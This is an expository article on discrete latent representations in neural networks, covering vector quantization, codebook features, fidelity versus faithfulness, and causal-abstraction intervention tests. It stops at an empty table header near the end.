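# Discrete Latent Representations in Neural Networks: Faithfulness and Human Readability

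## What a discrete latent representation is

A discrete latent representation describes a neural network's hidden state with symbols from a finite set instead of real-valued vectors. The symbols may be entries in a learned list, strings of bits, the states of a small machine or the variables of a computer program. Engineers use such representations for planning and for compressing images and speech. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, hope that a person can follow a short record of symbols where they could not follow the numbers. But a symbolic description can predict a network's outputs without matching its inner workings, and a description that does both can still be unreadable.

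### Hidden states and why they are hard to inspect

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes one list of numbers from another. The lists between the input and the output are the network's hidden states. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has one hidden state at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A recurrent network works through a sequence one step at a time and carries its hidden state forward as memory. At each step, it computes an action or prediction from the current state, then combines that state with the next observation to get the next state.

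Anyone can print these numbers out, but they are hard to interpret. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) point out that each vector mixes many different pieces of information, and that its features are never fully off, only active to some degree. A feature value of 0.52 may represent fair confidence that something is present, or certainty that it is present but weak. One number can even carry several separate facts. Suppose three later units compute x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from the same number x. The first result is the largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so the layers that follow can treat low, medium and high values as three unrelated signals rather than as amounts of one thing.

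Real-valued vectors also almost never repeat exactly, so it is hard to find other inputs that put the network in the same state. With a finite set of symbols, a researcher can collect every input that produced symbol 17, for example, and look for what they share. Bizzaro and Serafini (2026), in *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, list this among the advantages of bit vectors, since two states are the same exactly when all their bits agree. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, adds that giving two video clips the same symbol amounts to claiming that they are similar, which a statistical test could refute.

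Symbols also limit how much information can pass to later layers. Tamkin and colleagues calculate that a hidden state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits, while choosing one vector from a list of 10,000 carries 14 bits and choosing eight carries 91.

None of this gives a symbol a meaning. Liu states that a symbol with index 5 has no intrinsic content, and that someone has to establish its meaning by checking which conditions produce it. In its plain-language account of codebook features, Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that many of the symbols in its larger language model look uninterpretable at a glance.

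### Vector quantization, step by step

The most common way to turn vectors into symbols is vector quantization, a signal processing technique developed for data compression. It uses a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors called codes, each of which can replace a hidden state. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built vector quantization into an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that compresses an input and a decoder network that rebuilds it. Their model, the VQ-VAE, has the codebook between the two networks.

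Given a hidden vector h = (2, 1) and a codebook of four codes, the procedure first measures how similar h is to each code.

| Code | Vector | Distance from h | Cosine similarity to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| B | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C | (0, 2) | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| D | (−1, −1) | 3.61 | −0.95 |

The VQ-VAE then chooses the code closest to h in ordinary distance, which is B. Tamkin and colleagues instead use cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length. Their rule would choose A, because A points in exactly the same direction as h, though it is half as long. The symbol a state receives therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of measure.

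Suppose the choice is B. The network now passes on (2, 0) instead of (2, 1), losing the 1 in the second coordinate. A different hidden state, say (2.2, 0.3), is also nearest to B, so the network can't distinguish the two from this point on. It keeps only one symbol out of four, or two bits.

Some designs use several codes at once. Tamkin and colleagues add up the k most similar codes, so with k = 2 the example would yield A + B = (3, 0.5), the sum of one of six possible pairs. This keeps more information, but the number of possible states grows very fast as k increases. Choosing eight codes out of 10,000 allows roughly 2^91 different sums, far too many to list. Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) join several codes end to end in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, and remark that many discrete pieces together approximate a continuous representation. A vector built from many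 codes can therefore be technically discrete but have few of the benefits of discreteness.

Choosing the nearest code makes a network harder to train. Networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how the error, or loss, would change if each number in the network moved slightly, and then adjusts the numbers to reduce it. But if h moves from (2, 1) to (2.01, 1), the nearest code is still B and the output does not change, so the derivative is zero. On the border between two codes, the output jumps, so there is no derivative. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, describe the same obstacle for units that output only 0 or 1. One of the remedies they compare is the straight-through estimator, which makes the discrete choice when computing the output but copies the gradient back past it as though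 the choice had not happened.

In the example, suppose the gradient of the loss at the decoder's input is (0.4, −0.6), so lowering the first coordinate and raising the second would reduce the loss. The estimator copies this gradient unchanged to h. Training actually moves h by changing the encoder's weights, but if h could move directly, a step of size 0.5 would take it from (2, 1) to (1.8, 1.3). The nearest code would now be A, at a distance of 1.13 against 1.32 for B, so the next pass through the network would use A.

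A smaller step, of size 0.1, would take h only to (1.96, 1.06), where B is still nearest, so the loss would not change even though the copied gradient pointed to an improvement. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the method biased because the copied gradient is not the true one, but reports that it worked for optimisation in all the applications tested. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some authors use the name for the crude copy just described and others for an estimator that they derive from a probabilistic model of the unit.

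The codes themselves have to learn too. The loss of the VQ-VAE has three parts, where e is the chosen code and sg[·] (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that the algorithm treats as a constant:

L = reconstruction loss + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β‖h − sg[e]‖²

The reconstruction loss trains the decoder and, through the straight-through copy, the encoder. It doesn't train the codes, because the copy bypasses them. The middle term moves the chosen code towards the hidden vector, so B would move from (2, 0) towards (2, 1). The last term pulls the encoder's output towards its code and keeps it from growing without limit. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made no difference. In Tamkin and colleagues' models, the gradient of the training loss also reaches the codes the network chose.

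Some training methods avoid the copy. One starts with soft mixtures of the options and gradually hardens them. Van den Oord and colleagues tried this from scratch and failed, because the decoder always learned to undo the softening and no real quantization took place. A model of this kind can therefore look discrete in a diagram while information still leaks through the mixture weights. Bizzaro and Serafini instead alternate between two steps on every batch. They first train the part that predicts the next state on hard bits, as it will run later, and then train the whole model on probabilities. In their measurements, this did at least as well as the straight-through estimator.

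### Other discrete forms

A ternary bottleneck rounds every unit of a small vector to −1, 0 or +1. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) used such bottlenecks to turn game-playing networks into Moore machines, which are state machines where each state has a fixed output and the current state and input symbol determine the next state. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) describes the possible states in the same design as all the combinations of unit values. Eight ternary units therefore allow 3^8 = 6,561 states.

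Each entry in a binary latent vector is either 0 or 1. Bizzaro and Serafini round each encoder output to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.5, and represent an image of a sliding-tile puzzle with 64 bits. Eighteen bits would be enough to number the puzzle's 181,440 reachable positions, so one position could receive many different bit patterns. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) uses the bits as true-or-false statements for a planning program, and warns that rounding an ordinary network's outputs after training is not enough. The decoder must be trained on zeros and ones to turn bits back into images.

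A categorical program variable is a named slot that can hold one of a limited number of values. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer's hidden state to such slots, which lets them convert the trained model into Python code. Some slots hold numbers. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) gives the example of a categorical variable that identifies a token and a numerical one that stores its count.

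### Which network the symbols describe

A representation is called discrete whether its codebook was fitted to a frozen network, added to a network that was then retrained with it, or built into the architecture before training started. The symbols are evidence about a different network in each case: the frozen one, the retrained one, or the one trained with the codebook from the start.

Liu's study is a clear example of fitting codes to a frozen network. Liu fitted eight codes to the vectors produced by V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder, without changing the encoder. Five of the eight codes were used. Their frequencies differed significantly between contrasting kinds of action, but the codes shared only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information with the kind of action, while eight codes can carry up to 3 bits.

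Liu slightly overstates the case when he attributes any structure in the symbols "entirely" to the encoder because the encoder could not adapt to the codebook. He acknowledges elsewhere that the quantizer has its own biases, including the number of codes and a tendency to force points into clusters. Nearest-code assignment divides a smooth continuum as readily as it finds separate clusters, and Liu interprets his results as graded differences between actions, without categorical boundaries. So the symbols describe the original network's states, but the quantizer may have created some of the borders between symbols.

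A network with a codebook fitted from outside still runs on its hidden states, not on the codes. To test whether the codes hold the information the later layers need, researchers have to replace the hidden states with them, and the network may then perform poorly. Tamkin and colleagues tried this with a 24-layer language model, freezing its weights and training only the codebooks. Running on codes, the model predicted 31.2 per cent of next tokens correctly, or 28.4 per cent when the codebooks were trained only to reconstruct the hidden states.

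When all the weights were free to change with the codebooks in place, the same model's accuracy rose considerably, to 46.2 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for a version finetuned without codebooks. Some of the gain over the frozen model may come from adapting to the Wikipedia articles in the test rather than to the codes. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that they are "interpreting a new network rather than the original one". Their findings about a code hold for the retrained network. Applying them to the original would require evidence that the two networks compute their answers in the same way, and similar accuracy is only weak evidence of that.

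Koul and colleagues' method falls between fitting and retraining. They train the bottlenecks on hidden states recorded from a finished network, then insert them into it. They finetune only if performance drops, training the network to match the original's action probabilities. The network therefore keeps its original weights only when insertion alone is enough.

When a network is built with a discrete step, as in the VQ-VAE or a Transformer Program, there is no earlier network for its symbols to misdescribe. Friedman and colleagues' Python program is functionally identical to the network it came from, which is not guaranteed for a codebook fitted after training. But that network is a specially restricted transformer, so its program is not direct evidence of how an ordinary transformer solves the same task.

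Building the restriction in can also make learning harder. Koul and colleagues could not train good discrete networks from scratch on Atari games that ordinary recurrent networks learned. Tamkin and colleagues' 24-layer model reached only 38.5 per cent when trained with codebooks from random weights, though it also lacked the other versions' long pretraining. The penalty is sometimes slight. On small colour images, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per dimension, while a comparable continuous model needed 4.51 (lower is better).

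### Sparse autoencoders as a borderline case

A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden vector using a few active latents out of many, and researchers usually fit it to a frozen network. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) starts from a version in which an encoder gives every latent a score, a selection step sets all but the k highest scores to zero, and a decoder multiplies each remaining latent's vector by its score and adds up the results. There are finitely many possible sets of remaining latents, but their scores are real numbers. If code B from the earlier example were a latent of this kind, the output could be 0.7 × B or 3 × B, whereas a codebook can only return B itself. Tamkin and colleagues describe this as a contrast between features as directions and features as points.

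This half-discrete status matters for labels, the words or sentences meant to describe what a latent unit (a code, a machine state or a sparse autoencoder latent) represents. Most of the evidence on labels comes from sparse autoencoders. Applying it to strictly discrete codes is an inference, which could fail because those codes have no activation strengths. Quirke and colleagues show a unit from a small language model that fires in a coding context, mostly inside Python documentation strings, through the top 70% of its activation range. At lower strengths it fires in all sorts of text, so a label that mentioned only code would describe the strong activations but not the weak ones.

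They also came close to testing the inference by setting every surviving score to 1. The main comparison used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a network component's output from its input. A language model wrote an explanation for each unit, and the researchers scored how well it identified where the unit fired. When every unit counted equally, the binary units matched or beat the continuous ones. When units were weighted by how often they fire, the binary ones often did slightly worse. Putting the binary units into the model also raised its prediction error more than putting in the continuous ones.

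The reason seems to be a group of binary units that fire extremely often, with no pattern anyone could identify. The most active fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous unit fired on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these units had taken on information previously carried by weak activations. If they are right, strict discreteness makes the typical unit easier to label, but unlabelled information remains elsewhere in the representation. Their experiment did not include codebooks like those Tamkin and colleagues train, in which the rest of the network adapts to the codes, so it is unclear how far the result extends to them.

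## Predicting a network's outputs and reflecting its computation

The simplest way to check a symbolic description of a network is to give both the same inputs and count how often their outputs match. Even if the outputs always match, the description may compute them differently from the network, which is harder to check.

### Output fidelity and task accuracy

The share of matching outputs is the description's output fidelity. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, extracted small decision trees from trained networks and defined fidelity on a test set T as

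Fidelity = 1 − Prob{f_DT ≠ f_N | T}

where f_N is the function the network computes and f_DT is the function the tree computes. In practice, this is the number of test inputs on which the two agree, divided by the number of test inputs. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. It matters only for task accuracy, the share of inputs a system gets right.

Suppose a network answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A description that answers all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it disagrees with the network on the network's ten mistakes. A description that gives the same answers as the network, including the ten mistakes, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%, so it predicts the network's outputs better.

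We can infer little about fidelity from accuracy alone. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) replaced the later layers of an image classifier with logical rules. On one set of three road scenes, the classifier labelled 90.2% of test images correctly and the rules 81.6%. Fidelity, the share of images on which the two agreed, could be anywhere from 71.8% to 91.4%. Both must have been right on at least 71.8% of the images, and the gap in accuracy means they disagreed on at least 8.6%.

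The measure comes from rule extraction, which turns trained networks into if-then rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, review 89 papers and date the first method to 1988. They trace the field's standard criteria to a 1995 taxonomy by Andrews and colleagues, which scored the quality of extracted rules in four ways.

| Criterion | What it measures |
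|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the rules give the correct answer |
| Fidelity | How often the rules give the network's answer |
| Consistency | Whether rules extracted after different training runs classify the same inputs alike |
| Comprehensibility | How easily a person can understand the rules, usually judged by their number and length |

None of these compares the steps inside the rules with the steps inside the network. The taxonomy separated "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a black box, from "decompositional" ones, which extract rules for individual hidden units and then combine them. These categories describe how a method obtains rules, and a method that looks inside a network can still describe it incorrectly. Townsend and colleagues argue that their mostly decompositional rules faithfully represent how the classifier works. Each condition in a rule refers to one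 of the network's image filters being strongly or weakly active, so the symbols correspond to real parts of the network. However, a decision-tree algorithm learned the rules from filters that were active on the same images, and two filters can be active together without either activating the other.

### A parity example

Faithfulness is how closely the parts of a representation, and the interactions between them, match the network's internal computation. The difference from fidelity is easiest to see on a task with a known solution. For example, a recurrent network can read a string of 0s and 1s and output 0 when the number of 1s so far is even and 1 when it is odd.

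Suppose the network's hidden states fall into four tight clusters, E1, O1, E2 and O2. Reading a 0 leaves the network in its current cluster. Reading a 1 moves it to the next cluster in the list, or from O2 back to E1. In effect, the network counts 1s modulo four, though the task only requires counting them modulo two.

| Symbol read | Network's cluster | State of a two-state machine | Output of both |
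|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | E1 | Even | 0 |
| 1 | O1 | Odd | 1 |
| 0 | O1 | Odd | 1 |
| 1 | E2 | Even | 0 |
| 1 | O2 | Odd | 1 |
| 1 | E1 | Even | 0 |

A four-state machine with one state per cluster would give the same outputs, so both machines have 100% fidelity on strings of any length. The two-state machine leaves out the differences between E1 and E2 and between O1 and O2. The four-state machine keeps these differences but leaves out where in a cluster the hidden vector lies and how the weights move it to the next cluster.

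A different four-state machine, which tracks the parity and the last symbol read, also has 100% fidelity and the right number of states, but it misdescribes the network's computation. It changes state when a 0 follows a 1, while the network stays where it is. It is also in the same state after "1" and after "111", while the network is in O1 after the first and O2 after the second. Nothing in the network's clusters corresponds to the machine's record of the last symbol.

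Real networks keep more states than they need. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all parity strings up to length 10, then built a state machine from the hidden vectors it reached. The machine had far more than two states. When they merged states that gave the same outputs for every future input, two remained. In their explanation, training merges hidden states only if they come close to each other, and the states for short strings often stay separate. The final two-state diagram correctly summarises how the network treats strings, but it is simple partly because of the merging algorithm. Koul and colleagues minimise their game-playing machines on the same principle.

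### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

To find out which machine matches the network, a researcher can change the hidden state during a run and watch what follows. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the reasoning behind this: to have a particular causal structure is to satisfy a set of counterfactual statements about what interventions would do. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define as fixing a variable at the value it would have taken on a different input. It has four steps:

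1. Run the network on a source input and record the value of some part of its hidden state.
2. Run the network on a base input, but put the recorded value in place of that part, and let the rest of the computation continue.
3. Make the corresponding replacement in the symbolic description.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely a description fits the network when the fit is imperfect.

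In the parity example, replacing the whole hidden state would test almost nothing. A recurrent network has no other memory, so after the replacement it behaves exactly as if it had read the source string, and all three machines would pass. Putnam and Searle raised a related problem in philosophy when they argued that, on naive theories, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Geiger and colleagues note that these arguments assumed computations with a single undivided state at each step. Chalmers responded by requiring that the state have parts and that the causal relations among the parts match too.

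The replacement therefore has to target only part of the hidden state. Suppose the four clusters differ along two directions in the hidden space, one for parity (E or O) and one for the round (1 or 2). Replacing only the parity value moves the network from E1 to O1 and flips its output, which supports the claim that this direction stores parity. Replacing only the round value moves the network from E1 to E2 and doesn't change the current output or any later one.

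Outputs therefore can't distinguish the two-state machine from the four-state machine that follows the clusters, even under intervention, so the researcher has to look at the next hidden state. If the researcher moves the hidden state from E1 to E2 and then feeds in a 1, the four-state machine implies that the network will be in O2 instead of O1, while the two-state machine implies only that it will be in one of them. Another test is to damage the network. If some units matter only in E2, disabling them should cause errors exactly when the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 4. The two-state machine can't predict this pattern because it treats E1 and E2 as the same state.

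This does not make the two-state machine unfaithful. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a coarse description correctly captures a more detailed system. In Geiger and colleagues' formulation, the two must satisfy

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the detailed system (here the network), H is the coarse description, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the description, and τ translates the network's states into the description's. Intervening, running the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the description. This must hold for every intervention the researcher allows.

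The two-state machine passes if τ translates E1 and E2 as Even, and O1 and O2 as Odd. A 1 leads from either E cluster to an O cluster, so this grouping never produces a contradiction. Grouping by round (E1 with O1, E2 with O2) would fail, because a 1 leads from E1 to O1, in the same group, but from O1 to E2, in the other group. A single state would then need two successors for the same symbol. The two-state machine is therefore faithful to how the network tracks parity, unless someone reads it as a claim that the network has only two internal states.

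Geiger and colleagues also show how this works when a description has several parts. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The coarse description has one true-or-false variable for each pair and compares the two variables. In their hand-built network, each pair feeds two hidden units, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The units output (0, 0) if the objects are the same and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ. The coarse variable records only whether the two units are equal, not which object had the larger value.

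On the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), the numbers in the first pair differ and those in the second match, so the network's output is above zero, which means "no". On the source input (1, 1, 0, 0), the first pair's two units are both 0. If we copy those two values into the base run, the network's output drops to zero, which means "yes". The coarse description also gives "yes" when we change its first variable to "same".

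### Objections to intervention tests

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In a network trained on the same task, the researchers found no groups of units that matched the coarse variables. They found a match only after rotating the hidden space, so that each variable corresponded to a direction across many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small example where a failed test was misleading because the negative conclusion depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

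A good fit may mean little, however, if researchers can change the axes until a description fits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm fits any network if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, using language models with random, untrained weights. Those models could not do the task, so the perfect accuracy must have come from the translation.

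Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that instead store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. They think the allowed translations should depend on what the explanation is for, especially on whether it helps to predict new cases, but this leaves a good deal to judgement. Comparison with untrained networks is a more concrete safeguard, since a score that untrained networks also reach is not evidence about the effects of training. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so its complexity is worth reporting alongside the score.

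Discrete codes give researchers less freedom to choose a mapping that makes the test succeed, because a nearest-code rule fixes the symbol for every hidden state before the test begins. Researchers regain that freedom if they then group the codes in whatever way produces a success.

An intervention can also push a network into a state it never reaches on its own. An interchange intervention uses only values that occur on real inputs, but the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. In the parity example, the replacements land in another cluster only if the four clusters sit at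 the corners of a rectangle with sides parallel to the two directions. Otherwise they land in empty space. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured shifts of this kind in three popular intervention methods.

Whether shifting activations away from their natural values matters depends on how the network responds to the shifted values. Grant and colleagues build a small network that classifies inputs as A or B. The A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. This change comes entirely through a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so a researcher who naturally concluded that the added vector carries the information that makes an input an A would be mistaken. A shift can also have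 no effect in the contexts a researcher tests but change the output in another.

Some shifts are harmless, such as changes that later layers ignore. Whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final output may still disturb a layer in between. Grant and colleagues partly address the problem by adding a penalty that pulls altered states towards natural ones with the same variable values. In a synthetic test, this cut the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept interchange intervention accuracy above 99%. They acknowledge that the penalty reduces the risk of harmful shifts but doesn't remove it, and that they have no general way to identify which shifts are harmful. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence when the researcher also reports how far the altered states were from natural ones.

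### Faithfulness to the world

A description can be faithful to a network that is wrong about the world. If a parity network miscounts long strings, a faithful description of it predicts the same wrong answers. In research on world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions, "faithful" instead describes how well the network matches the environment.

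Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set two conditions. If s is the environment's state, a an action, f the true dynamics, r the map from environment states to hidden states, and f̂ the learned dynamics, then

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

so predicting from the encoded state must give the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding it. The second condition is that r never gives two different environment states the same hidden state. Causal abstraction has no such requirement, since its purpose is to permit the loss of detail. A finite set of symbols can never meet it for an environment such as a pendulum, whose angle varies continuously.

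To test the first condition, they ran each model's predictions forward and measured how well they matched the encodings of what actually happened, with 100% as a perfect score. One task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. When the model TD-MPC2 received the true physical state, it earned a reward of 878 and its prediction score was 83.4% after 30 steps. When it received a single image frame plus the velocities, it earned nearly as much, 865, but its prediction score fell to 5.0%. With the same type of input, another model, LeWM, had a prediction score of 94.4% but earned a reward of only 195.

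A controller trained for reward may have found shortcuts that don't depend on accurate prediction, or other parts of the network may have compensated. The abstract's claim that no model solved the task by faithfully modelling the environment needs qualifying, because the researchers' own variant of LeWM, given the true state, earned 757 with a score of 99.9%. Elsewhere they describe the results more cautiously, as counterexamples from three simple environments. These counterexamples still show that high reward does not imply an accurate internal model.

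### What sampled inputs leave unknown

Researchers nearly always measure fidelity on a sample of inputs. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no disagreement, a standard 95% confidence bound puts the disagreement rate below about 0.3%. The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way. A parity task has 2,046 binary strings of length 1 to 10, few enough to test them all, but about 10^30 strings of length 100.

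van Rossem and Saxe show how much can change between the two. They trained many networks with different amounts of data and different initial weights, and every one fitted its training strings. On strings of length 100, some answered perfectly, while others were no better than chance. The networks at chance had memorised the short strings as a branching tree, with no states that longer strings could reuse. A two-state machine would match such a network on every string it was trained on, and on only about half of the long ones.

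We can use a recurrent network's hidden states to prove that a finite machine extracted from it is correct even on strings outside the tested sample. If two strings lead the network to exactly the same hidden vector, it will treat every continuation of them identically. If reading any symbol from any known vector also leads to a known vector, the extracted machine is correct for strings of any length. This guarantee no longer holds if the extraction counts merely similar vectors as the same state, because a small difference between two vectors can grow over thousands of steps.

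## Codebook networks and what their codes cause

Intervening on a hidden state is simpler when the state is a discrete code, because the researcher only has to swap one code for another. Tamkin and colleagues intervened this way on transformers they had retrained to use codes, which they call codebook features.

### Where the codebooks sit

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector on its own. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from it. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on the outputs of the attention heads, the MLP blocks, or both. Each codebook replaces a component's output with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it.

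The residual stream has no codebook. When both the attention heads and the MLP blocks have codebooks, everything they add to the stream comes from codes. When only the attention heads have them, the MLP blocks still add ordinary real-valued vectors, so information can pass through the network without appearing in any code.

Training starts from a pretrained model and minimises a combination of two losses:

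L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(x), sg[x])

L_LM is the language model's usual loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. In the other term, x is a component's output, C(x) is the sum of codes that replaces it, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. The researchers set λ to 1. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without the MSE term the codes often grow during training and make training unstable. The stop-gradient lets this term move the codes towards x without moving x. The VQ-VAE's loss also moves x towards the codes, but here the researchers found they had to prevent this to avoid damaging the language model.

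### A state machine with a known answer

Checking whether codes correspond to anything real is easier on a task whose hidden states the researcher already knows. Tamkin and colleagues built a state machine with 100 states, each with 10 randomly chosen, equally likely successors. They wrote each state as two digits and gave the network one digit at a time, so the states 18, 00 and 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. The network had to work out which digits belonged together before it could identify a state and predict its successor. The network was a small transformer with four layers and vectors of 128 numbers.

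They analysed a version with codebooks on every attention head and MLP block, each with 10,000 codes and k = 1. In three of the four MLP layers, they found codes that fired reliably on the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in one of these layers fired on the 0 of state 40. Other codes fired on a particular digit when it followed a particular state, and there were 686 possible combinations. An MLP layer had only 128 neurons (the individual numbers in its vector), so it could not give each combination its own neuron. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

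The researchers then used the state codes as detectors. A detector's recall is the share of a state's occurrences on which it fires, and its precision is the share of its firings that are correct. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%. This is strong evidence that the codes detect states better than single neurons do, but a detector that combined several neurons might do much better than 70.5% if the original network spreads a state over many of them.

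Most codes never fired on the evaluation data. In the first MLP layer, only 11 of the 10,000 codes fired, compared with 1,027, 943 and 247 in the other three MLP layers. Some of the codes that did fire followed no pattern that the researchers could identify. In the later layers, more codes responded to several states, and states that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. The researchers suspect that the network switches in these layers from identifying the current state to preparing its prediction.

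They also swapped codes to test whether the network uses them, which the earlier results don't establish. They took a point where the network was in one state, replaced its MLP codes with those for another, target state, and let the rest of the computation run. They then measured how far the predicted probabilities were from those the network gives in the target state, averaged over 500 random transitions. Swapping the state codes moved the predictions almost all the way to the target's, and swapping codes that represent a state plus a digit made them nearly identical.

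Swapping the codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The network apparently stores the information in several MLP layers, so a researcher who tested only one might have wrongly concluded that the state codes had very little effect.

Each replacement is a vector that the network uses in normal operation, so the swaps are less artificial than adding an arbitrary direction to a hidden state. They are good evidence about what the codes cause, but the researchers measured only the next prediction, so the swaps don't show whether a code represents the current state or the coming prediction. A code that means "this is state 40" and one that means "a successor of 40 comes next" would have the same effect on that prediction. Some codes in the later layers may represent the coming prediction, since those layers merge states with similar successors.

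### What a single code costs

The model that produced these results was much worse at the task than the original. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting the next digit and the share of transitions in its generated sequences that the state machine allows.

| Codebooks | Codes summed (k) | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
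| Attention and MLP (the model analysed) | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Next-digit accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, while the share of valid transitions fell by 33 points. The successors are random, so even a perfect model would often guess the wrong digit, and accuracy doesn't reflect most of the damage. This limitation matters for the language models below because ordinary text has no list of permitted transitions, so next-token accuracy and loss are the main evidence that a codebook has left a model's abilities intact.

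With 128 codes, the model performed almost as well as the original. But each vector has only 128 numbers, so the list of codes is as long as the vector it describes. Choosing 128 codes from 20,000 can also convey about 1,100 bits, compared with about 13 for choosing one code from 10,000. The attention-only model kept its performance with one code per head, but it leaves the MLP blocks continuous, and the state codes were in those blocks. So no model in the table has both a single readable code for the state and the original network's behaviour.

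### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also finetuned a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Its loss was 2.41 without codebooks and 2.74 with eight codes per attention head, the version they chose to analyse. The first loss corresponds to about the same uncertainty as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens, and the second to a choice among 15 or 16.

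An ordinary model from the same family with only 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72 after finetuning on the same articles, so making the attention heads discrete raised the loss slightly more than removing 60% of the parameters. Using 64 codes per head reduced the loss to 2.55. Codebooks on the MLP blocks did worse, with a loss of 3.03 at 100 codes. Splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces and using 64 codes for each piece reduced this to 2.57, but that is 1,024 codes per output, again equal to the number of values in the vector.

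Codebooks reduced performance much less in a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Its loss was 1.57 after ordinary finetuning, 1.66 with eight codes per attention head and 1.57 with 100 codes on the MLP block. The claim that codebook models can match or outperform the original is true of this model but not of the larger one.

The researchers found codes for fights, names starting with B, years in the 2000s, and months after a preposition. A code can fire near its apparent subject instead of on it. The code for fights, for example, might fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later. The researchers compared codes with neurons again, using simple text patterns as the correct answers, and the codes' average precision was over 30% higher. They acknowledge that this comparison may be biased because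 they had first selected codes that looked easy to interpret.

To test what the codes cause, researchers looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens in a passage and kept those that seemed to track its topic. They then activated these codes at every token while the model generated text. In one condition they replaced one of the eight active codes in a head with the topic code, and in the other they replaced all eight with copies of it. They used a word search to check whether the generated text mentioned the topic.

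| Topic | No intervention | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
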